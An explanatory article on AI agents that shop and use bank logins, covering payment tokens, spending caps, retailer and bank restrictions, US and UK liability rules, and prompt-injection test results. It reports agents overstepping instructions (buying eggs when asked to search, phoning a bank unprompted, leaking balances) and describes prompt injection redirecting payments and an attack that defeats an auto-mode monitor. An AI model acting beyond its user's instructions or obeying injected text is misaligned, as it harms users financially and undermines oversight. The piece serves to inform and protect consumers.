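A virtual card number works at any shop unless the issuer blocks it. With a payment token, the card network also helps enforce restrictions on its use. Phone payments in shops already use similar tokens.

Mastercard announced Agent Pay, its token system for AI agents, in April 2025. An agent's maker first registers it with Mastercard. The user then adds a card, the bank confirms that the card is theirs, and Mastercard creates a token that stands in for the card and is tied to that agent. At checkout, the agent's software sends the token with a one-time code. Mastercard checks both, finds the real card and asks the bank for approval. A thief who copied the token couldn't use it elsewhere, because they would have no valid code to send with it.

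Visa announced a similar scheme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, the next day. It lets a user attach conditions to the token, such as a spending limit, and Visa checks each payment the agent requests against them. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol. An agent using it signs its visits to a shop's website with a secret key, and the shop can check the signature to tell a customer's agent from a program that copies prices or tests stolen cards.

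A token proves that the agent was allowed to pay, but it doesn't show what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, adds signed records of this, called mandates. If the user is present, the shop signs the basket and the price, and the user signs to approve them. If the user will be away, they sign an instruction beforehand that sets out what the agent may buy, the maximum price and when the permission expires. Changing either record afterwards would invalidate the signature. Another record shows the bank that an agent took part in the purchase.

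In the egg purchase, a shop and bank that required a signed instruction would have refused the payment, because the columnist had asked only for a search and would have signed nothing. But if he had signed an instruction to buy the cheapest dozen eggs for up to $35, the $31.43 order would have matched the amount and the item, and the signature wouldn't have shown whether those eggs were the cheapest available. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, argues that Google's protocol is no help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. That is a little too harsh, since a record of the original instruction makes a dispute easier to decide, even though it doesn't itself refund the money.

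By late 2026 these schemes reached most people, if at all, through a company's product, such as ChatGPT Wallet. Shoppers can't sign up for Google's protocol themselves, because it is a specification for companies to build on. Shops are also slow to adopt such standards. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that in May 2026 only 26 of more than three million websites scanned had the files for Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard that lets agents order from a shop directly.

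Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that it can check out in three ways. Two exchange structured data with shops that use Shopify or Stripe. At other shops, Muse's browser types card details into the shop's form as a person would. PPC Land adds that the user can decline all three and finish the purchase on the shop's own website.

### The same mistake, paid for in three ways

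Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one pack of printer ink for $40. The agent goes to the right shop but orders several packs and accepts an offer to send another pack every month. The user doesn't notice the subscription for three months. During that time, a thief gets the payment details from the agent's computer and tries to spend $500 at a different shop.

The table compares the user's main card with a single-use card capped at $100 and an uncapped token that works only at the ink shop. The amounts are before any refund.

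| What happens | Main card | $100 single-use card | Token locked to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders three packs | Pays $120 | Refuses | Pays $120 |
| Or it orders only two packs | Pays $80 | Pays $80 | Pays $80 |
| Three monthly deliveries follow | Pays $120 | Refuses | Pays $120 |
| The thief tries to spend $500 elsewhere | Pays, unless a fraud check stops it | Refuses | Refuses |

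If the agent orders three packs, the user could lose $740 in all with the main card, including the $40 they meant to spend. They lose $240 with the token and nothing with the single-use card, though with the single-use card they still have no ink. The token protects the user very well from the thief but not at all from the agent's mistakes, because the agent made them all at the permitted shop.

Ordering two packs instead of one initially costs $80 rather than $40 with any of the three. Only a cap close to the real price would stop it. A card capped at $50 would leave room for delivery and block both wrong orders. A token for the exact amount would also block them, provided the user read the total and noticed the error.

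None of the three cancels the subscription. The single-use card blocks the monthly payments, but the shop may still hold the user to the agreement and send reminders or a demand for the money. The user has to cancel with the shop as well.

### What gets past a limit

A spending limit doesn't stop a bad purchase that falls below it. Link tries to make up for this with insurance, and Muse is the first agent covered. PPC Land lists the cover as up to £500 for items damaged, lost or stolen, up to £500 if the price drops, up to £250 for returns without a fee, and up to £1,000 under a refund guarantee. The fee-free returns would help most with the 40 heads of garlic, but only if the grocer accepted them back. The published amounts are in pounds, and the page listing them has a notice that the feature isn't available in the reader's region. Muse launched only in the United States, so American users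 may have different cover.

Small charges can also add up. A writer for Sociologic gave an agent a wallet to pay for information from dozens of online services, and the agent spent $50 in a week. The news searches were good value, while the patent searches were a waste. The writer refilled the wallet but told the agent to stop after two paid searches with similar results. A card limit couldn't have blocked only the useless searches, because the issuer can't tell them from useful ones. The wallet's balance did cap the possible loss at $50.

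Locking a card to one merchant is a weak protection if that merchant sells almost everything. On a large marketplace, the payment often goes to the marketplace itself, so a card locked to it will also pay for goods from a dishonest seller there. An attacker who took over the agent could also make it buy gift cards from the permitted shop and send out the codes. A merchant lock works best with a low spending cap, which limits both kinds of loss.

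Spending limits don't keep personal details private. A shop needs a name and a delivery address, and usually an email address and a phone number. A fake shop gets all of these even if the card issuer refuses the payment. Delivery to a parcel locker hides only the home address. The details the agent itself stores may be worth more to a thief. A small-business blogger at HelpWithWeb noticed that an agent had accumulated a payment method, a home address and the logins used to manage websites, all of which would be available to anyone who took over the session. The blogger called a virtual card the one control that made the arrangement reasonable. A virtual card protects the money very well, but it doesn't protect the address or the logins.

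Agents can also charge cards other than their own. nekuda's *We Connected OpenClaw 🦞 with Instacart ChatGPT App* describes an OpenClaw agent that opened ChatGPT and ordered groceries through its Instacart app. OpenAI already had the user's card on file, so the agent didn't need one. Giving the agent its own card with a $50 limit would not have capped this purchase. OpenAI has since changed how shopping in ChatGPT works, so the same route may no longer exist, but any logged-in account with a saved card offers a similar one.

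Before connecting an agent to a shop, the user should check which cards the shop has on file. Removing them all is safest. If the agent needs to pay there, the user can save only a virtual card with a spending limit. The user should also check for gift-card balances, store credit and offers to pay in instalments, since an agent can spend through any of those without using a card.

### When the shop refuses the agent

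A shop may refuse to serve an agent even when the user has set every spending limit correctly. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant on September 20, 2026, twelve days after its launch (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). People who tried to shop there through Muse saw a warning that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off the site, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*.

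Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent partly because Muse didn't identify itself with a short piece of text in each request, as Amazon's terms require, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon also objected to Muse storing customers' logins and being able to open their account pages and order histories, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Meta replies that Muse can't see the passwords it uses. iProUP's *Amazon bloquea a la inteligencia artificial de Meta* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that Muse leaked anything.

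The complaint about access has some merit. An agent logged in to someone's Amazon account can see years of purchases, including medicines and presents, and may be able to use any saved card, as Operator did at Instacart. But these are risks to the customer, who may have decided to accept them. Amazon also has a large interest of its own, because people see advertisements while they browse and an agent can skip them. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue. Amazon also sends its own agent, Buy for Me, to other retailers' websites. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) objects that those retailers are included unless they opt out, though Amazon answers that Buy for Me at least identifies itself.

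American courts haven't settled whether a shop can keep out an agent its customer has chosen. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in shopping assistant, and in March 2026 it won a temporary order against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled that order on August 4. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise retailers, explain that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under federal and Californian laws against computer misuse. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

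That reasoning may not protect Muse. Comet runs on the user's own computer and acts on the user's instruction, as Daily Maverick notes, whereas Muse runs on Meta's machines and can continue a task without being asked again. Amazon can still argue that agents break its terms of service. The Perplexity case also continues. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. A ruling that an agent's visit isn't a computer crime doesn't oblige a shop to let the agent use its site.

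eBay and Kohl's, like Amazon, keep agents out to some extent, while Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify welcome them, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*. Smaller shops may block agents unintentionally because their fraud systems stop automated buyers. Kaziukėnas expects most websites to block agents that shop through a browser.

When Amazon blocks an agent, the user mostly loses convenience. The agent can still compare products elsewhere and name the best one, and the user can buy it from Amazon in a couple of minutes without giving the agent a card. Trying to get around the block isn't worth it, because the customer agreed to Amazon's terms and could lose their account. An agent shut out of a familiar shop may also choose an unfamiliar one, so a single-use card matters more if the agent is allowed to buy from sellers the user has never heard of.

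Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that outside agents are still no more convenient than going to a retailer directly. Amazon would rather people used its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Mint reports Jassy as saying that the assistant's American users spend 50% more per order than other customers. They may turn to it for bigger purchases, so the figure doesn't prove that the assistant makes people spend more, but it does show why a retailer would want to own the agent.

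Amazon and Meta were still negotiating in late November, and Herrera reports that the main issues were search results and advertising. Jassy has said that outside agents would have to offer Amazon a "fair exchange of value". If that meant showing agents sponsored products, or having agents favour them, users could pay more than necessary even on purchases within their spending limits.

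## What happens when an agent uses a bank login, and who bears the loss?

Unlike a payment card, a bank login rarely comes with a limit meant for an agent. Under Citi's online agreement (2026), customers who log in can send international wire transfers, take cash advances on a credit card and borrow from a loan account. An agent that made a serious mistake, or a thief who took control of it, could therefore spend borrowed money as well as the account balance.

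### What banks found in October 2026

On October 22, Axios reported that some of the largest US banks had detected AI agents working in their customers' accounts. Madison Mills, Axios' senior AI reporter, said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, violating the bank's terms.

There is little reason to doubt that customers share their bank credentials with AI agents. Several banks have written rules about it, and even a prominent defender of the agents accepted that it was happening. An agent that uses a customer's password leaves no separate record of its actions, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). A senior bank official told Axios that banks had trouble telling customer-authorised agents from rogue ones, according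 to Mother Jones.

The evidence that agents went beyond their instructions is much weaker. Mills said Axios had found what "appeared to look like" unauthorised actions, and gave the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* attributes the reports of calls to banks to unnamed people familiar with the matter. A bank can see what an agent did, but normally not what its user asked for. A customer who told an agent to get a fee refunded might be surprised that it phoned the bank, even though the agent had followed a broad instruction.

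Nobody has shown that customers lost money. Mills said the agents weren't hacking into accounts or emptying them. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* acknowledges that the reports don't establish any financial losses. In some cases a bank's own systems stopped the transaction, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. Morgan Stanley, which reportedly blocks outside agents, denied seeing any rogue ones on its platforms.

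The only figures come from the brokerage Charles Schwab. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, gets a daily report on blocked agents and said "it's not many", because people aren't using agents that way in their financial lives. He put attempts by major agents at "tens and twenties" a week, which is tiny for a company with tens of millions of accounts. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, and it could easily miss one that uses a customer's password in the customer's own browser.

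### Blocking, read access and the argument over both

Nine days before the Axios report, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agents" in. Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for the payments they make, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The bank wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. Wells Fargo has not banned agents outright, but customers use them at their own risk.

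Blocking can protect a customer from a bad transfer, but it can also cause trouble for someone whose agent did nothing wrong. Banks sometimes flag an agent's payment as suspicious and lock the customer out of the account, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*. If that happens on the day the rent is due, the customer may be unable to pay on time, even if the bank restores access later.

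Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could move idle money to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, estimates that if JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo paid 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits, it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, according to The Paypers. Banks would therefore have a reason to block even a perfectly safe agent, though their security concerns may still be valid.

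A customer with $10,000 in a typical checking account would earn about $320 to $490 more a year at those higher rates. That is a better return than they would get from most of the small jobs people give to agents. However, the customer could get most of the extra interest by opening a savings account and moving the money once, without giving anyone a password.

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, defended the agents after the Axios report. He argued that customers who share credentials with Muse, Instinct or Grok Bot may be breaking their bank's terms, but that "these are in no way cyberattacks". He wanted banks to support agents that act for their users, and cited American Express, whose customers can grant, limit and revoke access within Muse. He called read-only permissions "a sensible interim step" (The Blaze, 2026), but thought full write access with a customer's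 credentials was a different category of risk.

Sacks is right to distinguish an invited agent from a burglar, and his view of write access is closer to the banks' view than the argument suggests. But his defence doesn't help a customer who has lost money, because the more clearly someone authorised an agent, the harder it is for them to claim that its payments were unauthorised.

Most banks that block agents still allow read access through open banking, where a company such as Plaid collects account data with the customer's consent. Customers connect Plaid either by giving it their bank password or by approving access on the bank's website. Mother Jones mentions both methods and reports that such access goes against most banks' guidelines, but that objection applies much more clearly to sharing a password than to approving access through the bank. Chase, for example, tells customers never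 to share a password but says it supports data sharing through open banking providers.

With read access, an agent can point out that its user spends too much on restaurants, find forgotten subscriptions or warn that the balance won't cover the rent. At Chase, an agent with this access can't move money or pay bills. Schwab is developing a connection that would let outside agents check balances and do research, and Schwab's own permissions would enforce the limits. Google and Anthropic have added read-only finance tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. A read-only agent can still leak what it sees, as Shane Mac's did when it posted his balances to his colleagues.

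American customers can't yet count on having this option. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, adopted a rule that would have made banks share account data for free with companies the customer had authorised. Banking trade groups sued, a federal court stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the first deadline passed in April 2026 without effect. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. The National Law Review lists fees, and who counts as a customer's authorised representative, among the questions still open, so companies that make agents don't yet know whether they will have a right to the data or have to pay for it.

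### What customers agree to

Citi added an unusually broad section on AI agents to its online agreement in November 2026. If a customer gives an agent their login or other access to an account, Citi "will consider any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized". The customer is responsible if the agent misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate, even if the agent's actions conflict with the customer's instructions.

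The same applies if the agent leaks the login. Citi says it will treat anything done with the leaked credentials as authorised by the customer, whoever uses them. This goes well beyond making customers answer for their own agent, because they could also bear the loss if a stranger empties the account.

The section doesn't cover AI tools that Citi itself provides. It only "cautions" customers against using other companies' agents, although Citi says publicly that it doesn't let those agents log in. Another part of the agreement forbids giving the password to "any other person", but it's unclear whether that includes software. The same question matters in federal law.

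Under Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on November 24, the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer (Wells Fargo, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the agreement also counts all transactions started by an agent as authorised, and the bank takes on no duty to monitor them.

Much of this extends how Wells Fargo already treated people who were given access to a customer's account. The version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) in force from May made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they appointed to manage an account, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. Customers could appoint a guest who could only view the account, but sharing a password with an agent sets no such limit.

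Customers must withdraw an agent's authority in good time and, under a new requirement, keep evidence that they did so and show it to Wells Fargo on request, according to *Bankerna*, an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid. They remain responsible until the bank has been told. Wells Fargo correctly explains that customers can give and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so it can't always see when they do. But people rarely keep evidence of pressing a "disconnect" button. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asks what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway.

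In October, Bank of America publicly told customers not to share their username and password with anyone, including an AI tool "that offers to act on your behalf". EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that the bank also warned customers they may be responsible for what happens if they do. Both warnings are less specific than Citi's sentence about leaked credentials and Wells Fargo's demand for proof.

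Chase changed its terms on October 27 to prohibit outside services from using customers' logins. The National Law Review describes a version effective January 1, 2027, under which anyone who gives an agent access to their account is treated as having authorised everything it does. "There's a liability transfer," said Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, according to Durva More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. From December, PNC forbids agents to make transactions without its specific permission.

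### What US law treats as unauthorised

A bank can't use its terms to take away rights that federal law gives its customers, as *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Black Enterprise, 2026) notes in covering the recent warnings. Regulation E is the federal rule for debit cards and most electronic transfers from personal bank accounts. Under its official commentary, no agreement can make a customer bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. So the main question is whether a transfer made through an agent counts as unauthorised.

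Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the customer starts it "without actual authority" and the customer gets no benefit from it. But the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave that person the "access device", unless the customer had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means of starting transfers, and Wells Fargo's agreement includes a username and password in its definition.

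The exception applies even when the person given access breaks a promise about how they will use it. In the commentary's example, a customer who gives a card to a relative or colleague is "fully liable" if that person takes more than agreed. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has warned that the usual limit on customers' liability may therefore not apply to agents.

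No court or regulator has decided whether this exception covers AI agents. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. With Muse or dots, a bank could argue that the customer gave the login to Meta or OpenAI, which are organisations. That argument is weaker when OpenClaw runs on the customer's own computer, but the bank could then argue that the program was a tool and the customer made the transfer.

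A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer started it. Customers might argue that the exception can't apply because an agent isn't a "person", so they never gave their password to one. They would then have to name someone else who started the transfer, or they may lose the protection as well. A court could read the rule more generously, but someone deciding whether to share a password today should assume that they would bear the loss.

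Customers who grant only read access are less likely to suffer a bad transfer and, under this wording, less likely to have to pay for one. A connection that can't start a transfer doesn't fit the definition of an access device, so the customer has not handed one over. If money then leaves the account through a fault in the connection, the customer has a much stronger claim that the transfer was unauthorised.

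Regulation E also suggests an answer to Duffus's question. The exception ends when the customer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised, and the regulation doesn't require proof that the agent received the message. If Wells Fargo refused a refund only because a customer lacked that proof, it would probably be asking for more than the law allows. Customers are still much safer telling the bank in writing and changing the password than relying on this argument.

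Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. A charge is unauthorised if the person using the card has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit. The customer then owes at most $50, and nothing for charges made after reporting the problem. Card networks often waive the $50 under their "zero liability" rules, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. Both protections apply only to unauthorised charges, so they don't cover everything an agent might buy.

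A customer who sets a private spending limit can still be liable for charges above it if the spender had "apparent authority", meaning they reasonably appeared to have permission. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder responsible because he had handed over the card voluntarily. Telling an AI agent to spend no more than $500 looks quite similar. If the issuer enforces the cap, as it can with a virtual card, the customer doesn't have to rely on winning this argument.

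Regulation Z also lets credit card customers dispute a purchase they authorised if the goods never arrived or the shop didn't deliver them as agreed. They must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and they can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, so debit card customers rely on the card network's chargeback process, in which their bank asks the shop's bank to return the money.

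### Who would pay in three cases

The likely outcome depends on what went wrong and how the agent paid. These outcomes are predictions, because no court has ruled on such a case yet.

| What happens | Bank transfer or debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction | The customer probably pays | The customer probably pays, unless the seller agrees to a refund |
| A seller tricks the agent and delivers nothing | The customer probably pays for a transfer, but may get a debit card payment back | The customer can dispute the charge |
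| A thief takes the login or card details from the agent | The customer probably pays up to $50 if they report it quickly | The customer pays $50 at most |

**The agent misreads an instruction.** Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $180 electricity bill from their bank account, and it pays $1,800. The bank carried out the instruction it received, so it probably owes nothing. The customer can ask the electricity company to refund the extra $1,620, or leave it as credit towards later bills. The loss is temporary, though it could cause other payments to fail in the meantime.

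A mistake is far more serious if the agent enters the wrong account number. Citi warns in its agreement that the receiving bank may pay whoever holds the numbered account, even if the name doesn't match. A stranger could then receive the money and spend it before the customer can get it back. Regulation E generally doesn't cover wire transfers, so a customer should be especially reluctant to let an agent send one.

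On a credit card, who bears the loss depends partly on what the user asked for. Someone who told an agent to buy printer ink and received the wrong kind would struggle to call the purchase unauthorised. The columnist whose agent bought eggs had a better case, because he had asked only for a search. But he had logged the agent in to an account with a saved card, so the issuer could argue that the agent had apparent authority. Keeping the goods also weakens a user's claim, because the user has then benefited from the purchase.

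Shops are preparing for these disputes too. Target has changed its customer agreement so that purchases made through an agent count as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise. A shop can cite a term like that in a chargeback, where it normally has to show that the customer authorised the payment. Mondaq notes that it is not yet settled how a shop can show this when an agent made the purchase.

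**A seller tricks the agent.** Suppose an agent buys a $600 bicycle from a fake shop and it never arrives. If the agent paid by credit card, the user can dispute the charge for non-delivery, no matter who chose the shop. If it paid by bank transfer, the user probably has no right to a refund. Travel with Grant, a travel blog, reports that under its 2025 terms Wells Fargo no longer treats a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster persuaded the customer to make it. A bank would presumably do the same if the fraudster persuaded the customer's agent.

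Prompt injection makes it harder to decide who bears the loss. A fake shop lies about a bicycle the user wanted, but a criminal who hides instructions in a web page might make the agent send $600 to an account the user has never heard of. The user could argue that the criminal started that transfer without authority, and the bank could reply that the agent started it with a login the customer had supplied. The commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief gets the access device from the customer through fraud or robbery. But a criminal using prompt injection never needs the password, so the comparison isn't exact and either side could win.

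**The customer's case is strongest when a thief takes the password from the agent.** The customer gave the login to the agent, not to the thief, so the exception in Regulation E, as worded, shouldn't apply. Citi's term on leaked credentials would produce the opposite result, but it probably can't be enforced against a consumer to that extent. Carelessness doesn't change this, because the commentary on the regulation forbids banks from making customers bear more of the loss for being negligent, even if they wrote their PIN on their debit card.

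It could be difficult to prove that a thief, rather than the agent, made a transfer. By law, the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised, but its records may show only that someone used the correct password. ConsumerAffairs advises people to keep the instructions they gave an agent, the spending limits they set and the purchases they approved. A record that the agent was idle at the time of the transfer would be especially useful. A bank normally has ten business days to investigate, and if it needs longer, it usually has to credit the account provisionally in the meantime.

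The customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. They owe at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen the login, and up to $500 if they take longer. If they don't report the theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, they may have to bear the full loss from any transfers after that deadline that a timely report would have prevented.

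If a thief takes $3,000 in September and $4,000 the following January, and the customer reports neither until February, the customer could lose up to $500 of the first sum and all of the second. People who let an agent handle their statements are more likely to report theft late, since they may have stopped reading the statements themselves. Bank alerts sent to the customer's phone are a better safeguard, provided the agent can't turn them off.

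### Britain and the European Union

Under British and EU law, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but it can make the customer bear up to £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU. A customer who was grossly negligent with their login can lose the whole sum. This is harsher than Regulation E in the case of the stolen password, because a bank could argue that giving the password to an unapproved agent was grossly negligent. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

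Britain is more generous to people tricked by criminals into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally, as Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* explains. Callsign sells fraud prevention to banks, but the rule is well established. It covers bank transfers within the country, not card payments, and it wouldn't help someone whose agent had misread a bill. Because it was written for deceived people, it isn't clear that a customer qualifies if the criminal tricked only the agent. The EU has no refund rule that broad.

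Customers in Britain and the EU also have a safer way to let another company make payments. If the customer consents, banks must give access to companies licensed to read accounts or start payments. If a payment goes through a licensed company without the customer's authority, the customer's bank refunds it, then recovers the money from the company if it was at fault. An agent that works through such a company could pay bills without having the password. The customer has none of this protection if the agent types the password into the bank's website instead.

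British and euro-area banks also check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending most transfers. This check could catch a wrong account number that an American bank might act on, but only if the agent stops at the warning.

### What banks and agent companies are offering

On September 22, 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for payments made by AI agents. The banks want customers and shops to keep choosing how they pay and get paid, and want clearer disclosure when an AI takes part in a transaction. They also want more openness about how agents make decisions and better protection of customers' information, according to ConsumerAffairs.

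One of their complaints, PYMNTS reports, is that dispute processes leave out some of the companies involved. A chargeback, for example, involves the customer's bank and the shop's bank, but has no obvious place for the company whose agent ordered the wrong thing. Including that company would help customers.

The banks also worry that agents could steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. An agent might save $12 on a $600 bicycle by using a bank transfer instead of a credit card, but the buyer would lose the legal right to dispute the charge if the bicycle didn't arrive. If one such seller in 40 were a fraud, the average loss would be $15 per purchase, more than the $12 saved. Users can avoid this risk by telling the agent to pay only by credit card, or by not connecting the bank account.

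As reported, the principles are requests and intentions, and include no promise of refunds. The banks also can't settle who bears the loss by themselves. The Paypers reports that US officials have privately welcomed the restrictions on agents, but think the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise such systems and who is liable when something goes wrong.

People surveyed tend to expect the company behind an agent to pay for its mistakes, but neither Meta nor OpenAI is known to promise compensation for money that an agent wrongly moves out of a bank account. The insurance on Muse's purchases through Link covers things like damaged goods and returns, so it wouldn't apply to a mistaken transfer. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let other companies see when an agent is acting for a customer. It would help a bank recognise Muse and perhaps limit what it can do, but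 it wouldn't determine who pays for a mistake.

Robinhood, a US brokerage, offers separate accounts for agents, with limits and a switch that shuts the agent off, but leaves the risk with the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. This can still be reasonable for a small sum. A customer who puts $200 in such an account has no promise of a refund, but can lose at most $200 as long as the agent can't borrow or draw on other accounts. Someone who shares the login to their main bank account has no promise of a refund either, and risks everything in the account.

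## How often are agents tricked or mistaken?

The likelihood of an emptied account depends on three figures that people often confuse. The error rate is how often an agent gets a task wrong when nobody is interfering. The attack success rate is how often an attack works when someone tries one. The attack frequency is how often anyone tries one on an ordinary user. AI companies measure attack success in detail but errors only in some cases, and there is no reliable public estimate of attack frequency.

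That gap makes the risk to any one person very hard to state. Suppose 1% of malicious emails trick an agent. Someone who receives one a month has about an 11% chance that at least one works within a year, compared with about 0.1% for someone who receives one every ten years. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same warning about OpenAI's results, which show how often attacks worked in OpenAI's test environments, not how likely a real break-in is.

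### How often attacks work in tests

Most of the published results are in system cards, the reports that AI companies release with new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test that the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and British and American government institutes. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 prompt injections. People wrote the injections for public competitions, and Gray Swan kept the ones that worked against several models. In each scenario the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data or triggering an unwanted payment.

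An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 with a single attempt 0.1% of the time, and with 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attackers' success rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic reports results by how an agent works, not separately for email and purchases. When Fable 5.1 used tools, as an agent does when it reads Gmail through a connection, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. The rate was 4.1% when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, as an agent might at a shop's checkout. For this model at least, a connection looks safer than letting the agent click through a website.

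Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection. Anthropic measured the effect of these protections in its own browser test, which had 110 scenarios with ten attempts in each and used attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without the protections, 29 of the 1,100 attempts worked against Fable 5.1. None worked in auto mode, where software checks both the text coming in and the actions going out.

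| Model and test | Protection against injection | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan, September | None added | Success within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, September | None added | Success within 15 attempts | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, July | None added | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan, July | Whatever the public version has | Success within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
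| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July | Whatever the public version has | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser test | None | Share of all attempts | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser test | Auto mode | Share of all attempts | 0% |

The July figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The 16.5% rate is for Meta's Muse Spark model, not the Muse agent, which also has Sentinel checking its actions.

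The zero in the last row is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that auto mode stops every attack. The ten attempts in each scenario are much alike, so it is safer to reason from the 110 scenarios than from the total number of attempts. Even if attackers could break into 2.7% of such scenarios, a test of 110 would have about a one-in-20 chance of finding none. The testers also hadn't designed their attacks to beat auto mode. Willison reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher he rates highly, found an attack on auto mode in Claude Code that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Rehberger attacked a coding agent, so the 80% can't be applied to email, but his result shows how far a fixed set of attacks can understate what a determined person can do.

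In another example, an older version of Gray Swan's automated attacker for coding tasks succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 with no added protection. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. These conditions were highly permissive, as Anthropic says, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A criminal writing to a stranger's agent doesn't know how the owner has set it up. Still, an attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, and the attacker can improve after the model's release.

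The model named on the product may not handle every request. If one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possibly involving hacking or biology, the request goes to an older Claude model. This happened in about 16% of the browser attack attempts on Fable 5.1, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. By that count, attacks worked roughly 12% of the time after a switch and less than 1% of the time otherwise.

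### Which models resist best, and is the problem shrinking?

Resistance to attacks has improved quickly. An earlier version of Anthropic's browser test used 129 scenarios and no protections. VentureBeat reports that attacks in that test worked in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026. Two months later, the figure for Opus 5 was 3.70%.

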